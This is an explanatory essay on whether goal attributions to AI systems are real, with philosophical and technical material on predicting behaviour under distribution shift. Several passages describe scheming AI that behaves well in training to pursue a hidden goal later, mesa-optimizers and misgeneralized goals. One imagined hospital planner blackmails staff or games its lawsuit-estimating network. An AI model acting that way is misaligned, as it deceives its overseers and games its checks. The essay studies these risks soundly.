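# Out-of-distribution prediction and the dispute over whether AI goals are real

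## The intentional stance and the problem of new situations

A goal attribution is a claim that a system has a certain goal. People use such claims to explain or predict what the system does. For example, someone might say that a chess program moved its queen out of danger because it wanted to keep the queen, or an engineer might think that a chatbot is trying to please its users. Philosophers disagree about what makes these claims correct. Some judge a goal attribution by how well it predicts and explains behaviour, while others accept it only if something inside the system plays the part of that goal in causing the behaviour.

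When a system does familiar things, both camps make the same forecasts, so their disagreement can seem to make no practical difference. It matters more for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train and test a system under one set of conditions and then release it into others. An out-of-distribution prediction is a forecast about conditions unlike any in which people have trained or observed the system, and AI safety depends heavily on such forecasts.

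### Three stances

Much of the vocabulary here comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. He explained them again with everyday examples in *True Believers* (1981).

A person who takes the physical stance predicts a thing's behavior from what it is made of and the laws of nature. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. A person who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes the thing will do what its makers designed it to do. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. That prediction holds only while the clock works as designed. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, to use Dennett's example, the observer has to return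 to the physical stance.

The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett's example is a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. An observer can expect the mouse to head for the cheese without knowing anything about its brain or about how mice perform in mazes.

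The advantage of the intentional stance is that it requires less information and calculation. Dennett applied all three stances to a single chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict its moves by tracing the electrical energy through the circuits or following the program one instruction at a time, but by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict in either way. The opponent can instead ask which move would be best, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the position on the board. This seldom picks out a single move, but it cuts a long list of legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen worth considering, without any information about the insides of the machine.

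The intentional stance simplifies prediction by assuming that the system is rational. In the chess case, Dennett meant only that the design is optimal for a certain goal, or a weighted set of goals, within certain constraints. Without some such assumption, an observer can't predict anything from a system's beliefs and desires. Someone who knows that a mouse fears cats, but not whether it acts on its fears, cannot rule out that it will walk up to the cat. Users of the stance therefore start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward when their predictions fail. They also take on an extra risk. Like a design-stance prediction, an intentional prediction fails if the machine breaks, but it can also fail when the machine works exactly as built, because the design was poor for the case at hand.

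### Instrumentalism and realism

Instrumentalism about goals holds that attributing a goal to a system is correct to the extent that it predicts and explains the system's behaviour, whatever the system is like inside. Realism about goals holds that the attribution is correct only if something inside the system plays the role of that goal in causing its behaviour. An instrumentalist can say that the chess program wants to protect its queen and mean that this description predicts its moves. A realist who says the same thing is also making a claim about the program's workings, which could be false even if every prediction came true.

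Philosophers have long had a parallel argument about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates it with Rudolfo, an imaginary alien of unknown construction who settles in the United States, becomes a tax lawyer and follows football. Philosophers who identify belief with a pattern of actual and potential behaviour can credit Rudolfo with beliefs straight away, while those who require an inner representation must first learn what is inside his head.

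Dennett's later position, the "mild realism" of *Real Patterns* (1991), lies between the two views. It holds that goals and beliefs are real patterns in behaviour, but that an observer can pick them out only by taking the intentional stance. Dennett had earlier called his account instrumentalism, but Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that he came to regard that label as a tactical error.

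### Training, reward and distribution shift

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a camera image or a passage of text, into an output. The output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the network on many examples, scores the results, and each time changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. When a system learns by acting, the score is called its reward. Designers choose the reward to represent the intended objective, which is what they are training the system to achieve.

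Training produces a policy, the rule by which the system chooses an action for each input. The policy is distinct from the reward, which is part of the training process. The designers can switch off the reward when training ends, and the policy remains. Training selected the policy for the actions it produced on the inputs that happened to come up, which does not guarantee that it contains a copy of the reward or of the designers' purpose. This also limits the design stance, because the engineers know the procedure that produced the policy, but they did not write the policy and usually cannot determine it by inspecting the weights.

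The training distribution is the mix of inputs used to train a system, including how often each kind appears. Distribution shift is a change in that mix. For example, a driving policy trained on dry roads in California faces a distribution shift in a Norwegian winter. Inputs similar to those used in training are in-distribution, and inputs that differ in some way that may matter are out-of-distribution. Developers routinely set aside some examples and test the finished system on them. If these come from the same mix as the training examples, a high score is good evidence of how the system will perform on similar inputs, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform in unfamiliar conditions such as snow.

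Distribution shift can cause two kinds of failure. Sometimes the system stops working, and the car slides off the road. In other cases the system remains competent but pursues an objective its designers did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and the standard example is an experiment with the video game CoinRun. This second kind of failure may be more dangerous, since the system can still act effectively.

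### Two goals that fit the same record

The difficulty for goal attributions can be put exactly. Let O be the set of inputs on which people have observed the system. For a goal attribution G, let G(x) be the action that a rational agent with that goal, and with the beliefs that go with it, would take on input x. Suppose that a rival attribution H satisfies two conditions:

- G(x) = H(x) for every input x in O;
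- G(x) ≠ H(x) for at least one input x outside O.

If the system has acted in accordance with G throughout O, it has also acted in accordance with H, so its record does not support one over the other. Yet G and H predict different behaviour in at least one new case. This is an instance of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several rival hypotheses equally well.

An imaginary robot sorts parcels in a hospital post room. Medicine belongs in the refrigerator and everything else on a shelf. During training, the robot earns one point for each parcel it puts in the right place. In this post room, every parcel of medicine happens to have a red label, and every other parcel has a white one. After training, the robot makes no mistakes. One observer concludes that its goal is to keep medicine cold, while another concludes that its goal is to refrigerate anything with a red label.

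| Situation | Observed? | Action if the goal is to keep medicine cold | Action if the goal is to refrigerate red-labelled parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine with a red label | Yes | Refrigerator | Refrigerator |
| Books with a white label | Yes | Shelf | Shelf |
| Medicine with a red label, after someone has moved the refrigerator next door | No | Find the refrigerator and use it | Find the refrigerator and use it |
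| Medicine with a white label | No | Refrigerator | Shelf |

Refrigerating red-labelled parcels is a proxy goal, meaning that pursuing it achieves the intended objective in training but may not do so elsewhere. Both goals earn full reward in the post room, so the reward does not make training more likely to produce one than the other.

A new situation does not always help an observer decide between two possible goals. Suppose that someone moves the refrigerator and the robot goes and finds it. A robot that merely replayed a memorised route would have gone to the empty corner, so attributing some goal to the robot now looks better than attributing none. But the success is equally good evidence for both goals, so it does not prove that the robot's goal concerns medicine. Only a trial with the white-labelled medicine would distinguish the two. Even that trial would leave other rivals, such as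 the goal of refrigerating anything in a pharmacy's packaging, because features that always occurred together in the post room can be separated in many other ways.

More observation of the ordinary kind does little to fix this. Let D be the set of inputs on which the two attributions disagree. If D has a probability of zero under the training distribution, an observer can't distinguish the two goals by watching parcels in the old post room, however many there are. If D has a probability of one in a million, an observer who watches 10,000 parcels has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one on which the attributions disagree. But if the robot moves to a hospital that uses white labels for everything, the two attributions disagree about every parcel of medicine.

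### The wasp and the cricket

The idea of testing a goal attribution by changing the conditions is much older than machine learning. Its most famous example concerns Sphex, a genus of digger wasp. The female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it home as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes inside, comes out again and pulls the cricket in. She seems to want to make sure that the nest is in order. In the version that the engineer Wooldridge popularised in 1963, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while the wasp is inside. The wasp brings it back to the entrance, then goes in to inspect the nest again. In this telling, the experimenter once repeated the trick forty times, and the wasp never changed her routine.

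The same logic applies here as in the parcel table. Under normal conditions, a wasp that wants to check its nest behaves just like a wasp in which each step mechanically triggers the next. The two behave differently when the cricket is moved. The first wasp has no obvious reason to check a nest it has just checked, while the second starts the sequence over. Dennett used the story repeatedly over some thirty years, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but turns out to be mechanical.

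The observations do not support the story as people usually tell it. *The Sphex story*, by the philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013), traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also tried the test on a second colony of the same species, where after a few trials the wasps dragged their crickets straight in. Wasps at a third site repeated the routine again. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham then tested a wasp of another Sphex species over several days, and each time she broke the routine after four to seven displacements. Wooldridge's probable source, a popular biology book of 1931, gave both Fabre's and the Peckhams' results in the same paragraph, but Wooldridge repeated only Fabre's first result.

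The most systematic trial Keijzer found is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. Brockmann tested 31 wasps and put each one's prey in 15 different places around the nest entrance. The wasps commonly repeated the visit, but not always or endlessly: twelve repeated it all 15 times, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

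Keijzer's history also weakens the inference that a wasp is mindless because it repeats itself. Some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow to get into position for pulling, so they need to go in again. Brockmann thought repeated entry was probably an adaptation to prey that can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. On either account, an agent that wanted its prey safely underground might also go in a second time. A test under changed conditions separates two hypotheses only if the tester already knows what each predicts there, and what a goal attribution predicts depends on what else the system believes and can do. Dennett observed in 1971 that when an intentional prediction fails, people first adjust the beliefs or goals they have ascribed, and question the system's rationality only later. If an observer can make such adjustments without limit, no result will count against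 the attribution, and the observer will learn little from the test.

In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith applies the wasp's name to AI, calling a system "sphex-ish" if its apparent pursuit of a goal comes from brittle rules of thumb that stop serving the goal once the inputs change a little. He treats this as a matter of degree. AlphaStar, a system that plays the computer game StarCraft, adapts to a fair range of circumstances in ways that reliably help it win, but he still considers it quite brittle in other respects. He also says that people who distrust goal attributions altogether can describe a system as a policy that earns high reward on the training distribution, and decline to predict anything beyond that. This position is consistent and claims no more than the record supports, but it provides no prediction about the white-labelled medicine.

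Dennett recognised that two good interpretations of a person could disagree about something important. In *Real Patterns* he imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, whose accounts of a woman named Ella agree in their general shape. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett held that both accounts might do equally well over the long run, and that there need then be no deeper fact that settles which of them describes her real beliefs. He allowed that enough detail about her might have revealed in advance what she would do, but argued that using such detail means abandoning the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. A realist about goals will answer that the detail might include the thing in dispute, an inner state that functions as a goal and has been guiding her behaviour all along. An instrumentalist can use whatever detail improves the forecast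 and still deny that any of it was needed to make the goal attribution correct. Someone may likewise have to look inside the parcel robot to predict, before the first white-labelled box of medicine arrives, what it will do. The dispute is over whether the need to predict new behaviour is a reason to accept realism about goals or only a reason to learn more about the machine.

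## The case for goals as useful descriptions

In *True Believers*, Dennett answers the objection that instrumentalism lets an observer credit anything with a goal. His example is the lectern in his lecture room. Someone could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett replied that this gives the observer no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and the observer made up the belief and desire to fit. By contrast, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict the behaviour of people, animals and chess computers.

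### What the Martians miss

That answer seems to make goals depend on the observer's limits. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection with a thought experiment about Martians who can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. These Martians have no use for the intentional stance. If having goals only meant being easier to predict with that stance, people would have goals from a human point of view but not from a Martian one.

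Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. They could watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. But he and countless other people could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who do not see this have overlooked a real pattern in events that have little in common physically.

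He then imagined a prediction contest. A human and a Martian watch a woman answer the telephone and hear that her caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and will pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and let out two people, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate a vast number of interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. The human can make the prediction without knowing about the junction, because a driver who wants to get home will deal with most of what happens on the way. The prediction therefore holds across many different journeys.

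Dennett argued that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works on a given system is a matter of fact. He concluded that having a belief is nothing more than being a system whose behavior the stance reliably predicts, and whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. The same account covers desires.

This leaves open what goes on inside. Dennett separated the claim that behaviour shows a pattern of belief and desire, which he thought nobody could seriously doubt, from the claim that a matching pattern of inner states produces it. He expected some version of the second claim to prove true, because he could not see how else a finite brain could cope with so many situations. But he regarded it as an empirical hypothesis, which someone can doubt without doubting that people have beliefs. Dennett also compared beliefs to centres of gravity. An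 engineer can use a crane's centre of gravity to predict whether the crane will tip over, although the centre of gravity is not one of its parts. Some critics attacked the comparison because they thought centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions, and others because they thought them obviously real.

### Interpretationism

Dennett's position belongs to a family of views that philosophers call interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.

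Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed other well-known versions. Davidson considered an interpreter who must work out the meanings and beliefs of someone speaking an unknown language, both at once. The interpreter can make progress only by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the surroundings, an assumption known as the principle of charity. Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and wants. He proposed looking for the set of beliefs and desires that best satisfies several constraints. For example, they should give Karl good reasons for what he does, and a person with his history ought to have them. Lewis also identified mental states with the physical states that play the right causal roles, so a philosopher can use this method of attribution without being an instrumentalist.

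Lederman and Mahowald point out that very simple creatures could have beliefs and desires under interpretationism, since the view does not require consciousness, sentience or intelligence. But on their account, a hypothesis explains behaviour well only if it also makes accurate predictions about circumstances that did not arise. An interpretationist therefore does not have to say that the parcel robot has both goals merely because both fit its past behaviour. If the robot would put white-labelled medicine on the shelf, the claim that it wants to keep medicine cold is already a poor interpretation, even though nobody has yet seen the evidence against it.

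In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply the view to large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which are trained to predict text. An interpretationist mainly asks whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They found hints, in how the models played games, of the rich planning that beliefs and desires would explain, but they did not consider the data decisive. They were much more confident that the models represent the world internally.

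### Agents and devices

Some researchers have tried to measure how well a goal explains behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A device description gives the outputs directly, as in "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating". An agent description gives a goal and works out the outputs from it, as in "keep the temperature close to the setting". A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. A falling stone is better described as a device, since a wish to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. AlphaGo's policy network can choose strong Go moves without searching ahead, but saying "it wants to win at Go" is still shorter than listing its weights, as a device description would require.

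The observer does not have to pick one device or one goal in advance. Let x be the inputs and y the outputs. The method takes a weighted average, called a mixture, over many devices d, and another over many goals u:

M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x)

Here w_d and w_u are the weights that the observer gives to each device and each goal before seeing any behaviour. The term d(y | x) is the probability that device d would produce the observed outputs, and π_u(y | x) is the probability that a roughly rational agent with goal u would do so. The agent can make mistakes. At each step it takes a best action with probability 1 − ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If the observer starts with equal odds on the two kinds of description, Bayes' rule gives:

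P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid containing four coloured balloons. The four balloons are the possible goals, weighted equally. A device chooses each move based only on its last move and what is directly in front of it.

Suppose the triangle is already moving right along an open corridor towards the red balloon, with the other three balloons behind it, and takes ten more steps to the right. Each step is the single best move for reaching the red balloon. If red is the goal, averaging over ε gives these ten steps a probability of 1/11. Red has a weight of 1/4 and the other goals contribute almost nothing, so M_g is about 1/44. If the triangle is a device, it has met the same situation ten times and made the same move each time. Averaging over all possible reactions gives an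 M_d of 3! × 10!/13!, or 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then about 87 per cent.

Suppose the red balloon is up a side passage. The triangle takes five steps right, turns while the way ahead is still clear, and takes five steps up. Every step is still the best one, so M_g stays at about 1/44. But a device can't tell the junction from the rest of the corridor, so to turn there it must have reacted differently to a situation it had already met five times. M_d falls to 1/17,640, and the probability of an agent rises to 99.8 per cent, because only the goal accounts for where the triangle turned.

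In the experiments, a path straight to the magenta balloon was about 940 times more probable under the agent description than under the device one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when the shortest route took 36, was still classified as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. Running in circles was classified as device behaviour. After 100 random moves, the device description had a probability of 92 per cent, although neither description predicted the moves well.

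One triangle headed for a balloon and then turned towards another. If the agent had to keep the same goal throughout, the device description fitted this path better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, the agent description fitted much better. Each change of goal lowers the probability of the agent description. Without this penalty, an observer could revise the goal after every surprise and would learn nothing. The observer can still keep attributing goals to the triangle by adding changes, but eventually the device description will be more probable.

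The probability depends on which goals and devices the observer considers and how much weight each gets, so Orseau and colleagues call it subjective. It also does not always identify the agent's goal. For part of the same path, the triangle could have been heading for any of several balloons, because the same corridor led to all of them. At such a point the observer can be nearly certain that the system is an agent without knowing which way it will go at the next junction.

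### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a certain goal. They represent the goal as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to more desirable outcomes. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese placed at random to its left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.

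The calculation first lists every average level of utility that the mouse could achieve. For each level it finds the policy that achieves exactly that much and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming that the mouse is perfect, or anything else about it that the goal does not require. Randomness in this sense is called entropy, so these are maximum-entropy policies. The calculation then picks whichever of them best predicts the real mouse and compares it with random guessing:

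MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. U is the utility function, π is the mouse's actual policy, and the maximum is over the maximum-entropy policies π* for U. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information it depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over the situations and actions that arise when the mouse follows π.

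If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80 per cent, and its average log score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing scores log(1/2), or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random has a MEG of 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69, because its movements are just as predictable from where the cheese is.

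When an agent's goal is unknown, a program can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a small grid where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. As they mixed more random moves into a policy, its score fell towards zero. They then tested optimal policies while enlarging the goal area from one square to as many as four. The score for the official goal fell because more policies now reached it by accident. But the search found that a narrower goal, reaching only the nearest goal squares, scored higher. If an agent that valued all four squares started beside one of the farther ones, it would go there, while an agent with the narrower goal would leave. So the goal that better predicted the observed behaviour could give worse predictions if the starting position changed.

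MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only behaviour on the distribution where they compute it. They suggest that deliberately changing the conditions might separate a system's "true" goals from spurious ones that correlate with them. If the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. This is the same problem as crediting a lectern with a wish to stay put, so it makes more sense to define goals over outcomes in the world.

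*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposed a measure that should be easier to compute. It is a ratio of two probabilities. The first is the chance of getting a given policy by drawing a reward at random and then choosing a near-optimal policy for it. The second is the chance of getting the same policy by drawing a policy at random. In small artificial environments, policies with high scores tended to stand still less and to pass through states with more onward routes.

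### Whether a measure can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such number can objectively measure a system's goals. Some of their objections concern cases where the mouse cannot affect the outcome. If the corridor contains no cheese, every way of moving is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering looks the same as pursuing the goal. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They conclude that the definition, without further conditions, makes an agent goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence.

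A defender has a fairly good answer to these cases. If the mouse's choice cannot affect the outcome, its MEG is zero however it behaves. Rajcic and Søgaard note that zero is also the highest possible score there, but the score measures the amount of evidence, not a percentage of the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues state that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not show that a system lacks it. A hungry mouse in an empty corridor would score zero, which is the right result for an observer who has seen the mouse only in that corridor.

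The problem of granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs down a corridor to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, some ingredient of it, or simply to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can separate such goals in general without precise definitions, which are impractical outside toy examples. An instrumentalist can reply that the candidates predict different behaviour when someone replaces the cheese with bread, and that candidates whose predictions never differ are the same goal. But the measures do not include such trials. In the original corridor, all the candidates get the same score, just as the parcel robot's two goals do in the original post room.

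Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move now depends on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This limits where people can use the measures, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and an observer's model of it, not a property of the system alone. Dennett's reply to Nozick applies here. The observer chooses the variables and the candidate goals, but does not decide how well those goals then predict. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as practical tools, provided that users state their assumptions openly. An instrumentalist can agree to that, but the score is still a poor guide to safety if its user forgets which situations it was based on.

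### Goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use a view of this kind to argue that scheming, a widely discussed danger, is unlikely. A scheming AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a hidden goal later. They reject the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals would lead a system to scheme than to behave honestly. They answer that the same kind of reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. Of all the functions that fit 992 worked examples of four-digit addition, almost none gives the right answers to new sums, yet networks trained on such examples do learn to add.

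Belrose and Pope believe that the argument gets its appeal from "goal realism", the idea that an AI system has a goal that explains the rest of its behaviour, as if the goal were held in a slot and a separate engine worked to achieve whatever was in it. This is stronger than realism as defined above, which requires only that something inside the system plays the part of the goal. They propose "goal reductionism" instead, which combines a philosophical claim with an empirical one. A reader can accept either claim without the other.

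The philosophical claim is that talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. Belrose and Pope support it by arguing that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour would also change in some possible situation, because otherwise the change would have no practical consequences. On this view, a goal depends on everything the system would do, including what nobody has seen it do. Two parcel robots with identical records can have different goals if they would treat white-labelled medicine differently. The philosophical claim therefore doesn't help us tell which robot has which goal.

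Any forecast has to come from the empirical claim about how networks work. Belrose and Pope hold that a network learns many heuristics, or rules of thumb, that different contexts activate. A separate goal slot would be inefficient, because the network would have to keep information useful for goals it does not have. They use an imagined hospital planner to argue that even an explicit inner objective might not describe what the whole system does. They also hold that training shapes nearly all AI systems to imitate some body of data. If people would describe the behaviour in the data as pursuing a goal, a similar description will usually fit the trained system, so an observer can predict the goal from the data.

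This is a useful starting point for a system that has learned from examples of human conduct, but it is less useful when the examples fit several goals, as they do in the post room. Belrose and Pope concede that they do not know which patterns in the data will have more influence out of distribution.

In the comments on the essay, John Wentworth agreed that it refuted a common version of the counting argument but defended a corrected one. In his version, the pressure that makes networks find compact, general solutions could also lead them to a general-purpose problem-solver that can work towards many different goals. He thought the essay's attack on goal realism was probably mostly right about language models and wrong about humans. He also objected that reductionism gives no special reason to reduce goals to behaviour, since someone could just as well reduce them to mechanisms inside the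 network. He added that training a whole network at once does not mean it will lack separate parts, since evolution shaped whole organisms and they turned out highly modular.

Another commenter thought the first AI systems with transformative uses might well have no hidden inner goals of the relevant kind, but saw humans as a problem for any general argument against such goals. Some change to a person's brain would presumably make them consistently pursue different goals, and people do scheme against supervisors who selected them for good behaviour. Anyone who argues that AI systems will not scheme has to explain why they differ from people.

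Most psychologists gave up behaviourism, the programme of explaining psychology through behaviour alone, decades ago. One argument in the discussion was that it suits AI better than it suits people, because the equations of common training methods directly make some actions more probable and others less so. That is true of the actions that come up in training. But training changes these probabilities by changing the weights, which also determine what the network does with every other input. The equations therefore do not show how the changed network will respond to an input outside training, such as a white label.

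### Predictions about unobserved cases

An instrumentalist who wants to predict how the robot will treat the white-labelled medicine needs a reason to extend a description beyond the cases that support it. One reason is that a short description that fits a long and varied record is unlikely to fit it by luck. Dennett, borrowing from the computer scientist John McCarthy, compared this to code-breaking, where the longer the coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated solutions both make sense of it. This is a good reason to expect a system that has coped with many obstacles to cope with another, but a weaker reason to choose one closely related goal over another.

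A particular goal is easier to attribute to a system that can sense and do a wider variety of things. Dennett observed that a simple thermostat could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about heat at all. He then imagined giving it an eye that can see people shivering, an ear for complaints, some knowledge of geography and the ability to learn to buy its own fuel from the cheapest supplier. With each addition, fewer interpretations fit, and the system becomes more likely to notice and respond to a change in its surroundings. A parcel robot that also read prescriptions and asked the pharmacist about doubtful boxes would give an observer much better grounds for saying that it cared about medicine. Dennett accepted that only a system with a suitable internal organisation could behave this way, so his test of belief limits how a believer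 can be organised internally, even though the test does not mention internal organisation.

A system's history can also give grounds for predicting its behavior from goals. Dennett thought that the intentional stance works on people because evolution designed them to believe and want mostly what they ought to. Training gives some reason to expect the same of an AI system, but only in conditions like those in which it was rewarded. Outside those conditions, an instrumentalist needs further evidence, whether from testing the system, the training data or the network itself.

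## The case for goals as inner causes

Realists about goals can explain why evidence from inside a network should help with prediction. In their view, a goal is something inside the system that steers its actions, and if it keeps working when conditions change, the system will keep pursuing that goal. The strength of this claim depends on what kind of thing a goal has to be. It could be a separate part that stores the goal, an objective the system represents and uses to choose between options, or any lasting internal pattern that causes goal-like behaviour.

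### Three strengths of realism

The most demanding version divides an AI system into two parts. One part, which Carlsmith calls the "goal slot", holds the goal. The other, the "goal-pursuing engine", holds whatever the system needs to achieve it, including a world model, which represents how actions lead to outcomes, and the ability to reason about means and ends. A car's navigation device works similarly, because the driver can change the destination without changing the map or the route-finder. If the parcel robot had a goal slot, an engineer could change "medicine" to "library books" and the robot would start refrigerating library books, finding the refrigerator as skillfully as before.

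Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. In a messily goal-directed system, goal pursuit comes from a mix of rules of thumb, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations, and the goals are hard to separate from the beliefs and abilities. He suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can often do an unfamiliar task decently the first time, which suggests a general ability to reason towards any goal. But someone may have no desire for a cookie until they walk past the jar. Rules of thumb can also work better than explicit reasoning in the setting where a person learned them. A bond trader's instincts may work better than careful calculation in the bond market but fail in cryptocurrency.

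Messy minds are a problem for the goal-slot version because their goals are tied to their abilities. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal welfare, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob would probably do the job worse however hard he tried, because his compassion would make him gentler with the animals and his distress would distract him. Changing a single entry wouldn't turn Fred into Bob. Carlsmith doesn't think this makes AI less worrying, since humans are messy too and some still seek power.

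A less demanding version requires only an explicit objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. If training produces a network that carries out such a search, the network is called a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. The behavioural objective, by contrast, is the one a system appears to pursue, judging by what it does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, though only the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap.

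Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective when conditions change, because it computes its actions directly from that objective. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. If its mesa-objective is to reach red things, it will do perfectly in training, but in a maze with blue doors it will navigate just as skilfully to some other red object. They acknowledge that they are assuming search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, and they consider it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

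The hospital planner that Belrose and Pope imagine counts against the idea that an explicit objective and a search are sufficient for predicting a system's behavior from its goal. The planner has both. A language model proposes several plans for an operation, a second network estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Someone who thought its goal was to avoid lawsuits might expect it, given enough plans to choose from, to find ruthless ones, such as blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery. Belrose and Pope expect it to find plans that exploit errors in the second network instead, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. To predict this, an observer must know what the language model tends to propose and what the second network measures, as well as what the designers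 called the objective.

A system can also represent a goal that explains only part of what it does. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) distinguishes the goals that a perfect inspection of a system's internals would reveal from those that the intentional stance would reveal. He compares AI systems to a company with a humanitarian mission. Its managers cite the mission to justify decisions and reject any option that plainly conflicts with it, but among the remaining options they often choose whichever brings the most profit or power. Someone who relied only on the mission statement would predict the company's conduct badly whenever the mission left room for debate.

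On the least demanding version of realism, a goal is any stable internal pattern that causes the behaviour, whether or not the system stores it in one place or uses it in a search. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) uses the term "cognitive pattern" for a computation inside an AI system that influences its actions, such as a circuit that makes a robot more likely to pick up rubbish when rubbish is nearby. A pattern has a lot of influence if it greatly changes the probabilities of actions in many contexts. Even a messy system can have a goal in this sense, as long as it contains a pattern that plays that role.

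This version risks becoming trivial, because everything a system does has some internal cause. It is informative only if the same internal pattern causes behaviour in many situations and changing that pattern would redirect the behaviour in all of them. For example, the parcel robot might have a group of artificial neurons that responds to medicine and makes the robot take it to the refrigerator by whatever route is open. If the robot instead had a separate, unrelated reaction to each kind of box, it would not count as wanting to keep medicine cold, even under this weak form of realism.

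### The argument from new circumstances

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah supplied two of the main ideas in the case for realism, although he did not argue for realism. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah 2018) compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax, which follows each possible continuation to the end of the game and assumes that the opponent will always make the best reply. The other looks up each position in a table that lists what to play. The two programs play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The minimax program then takes the new rules into account and still plays perfectly, while the other makes its old moves and loses to almost anyone.

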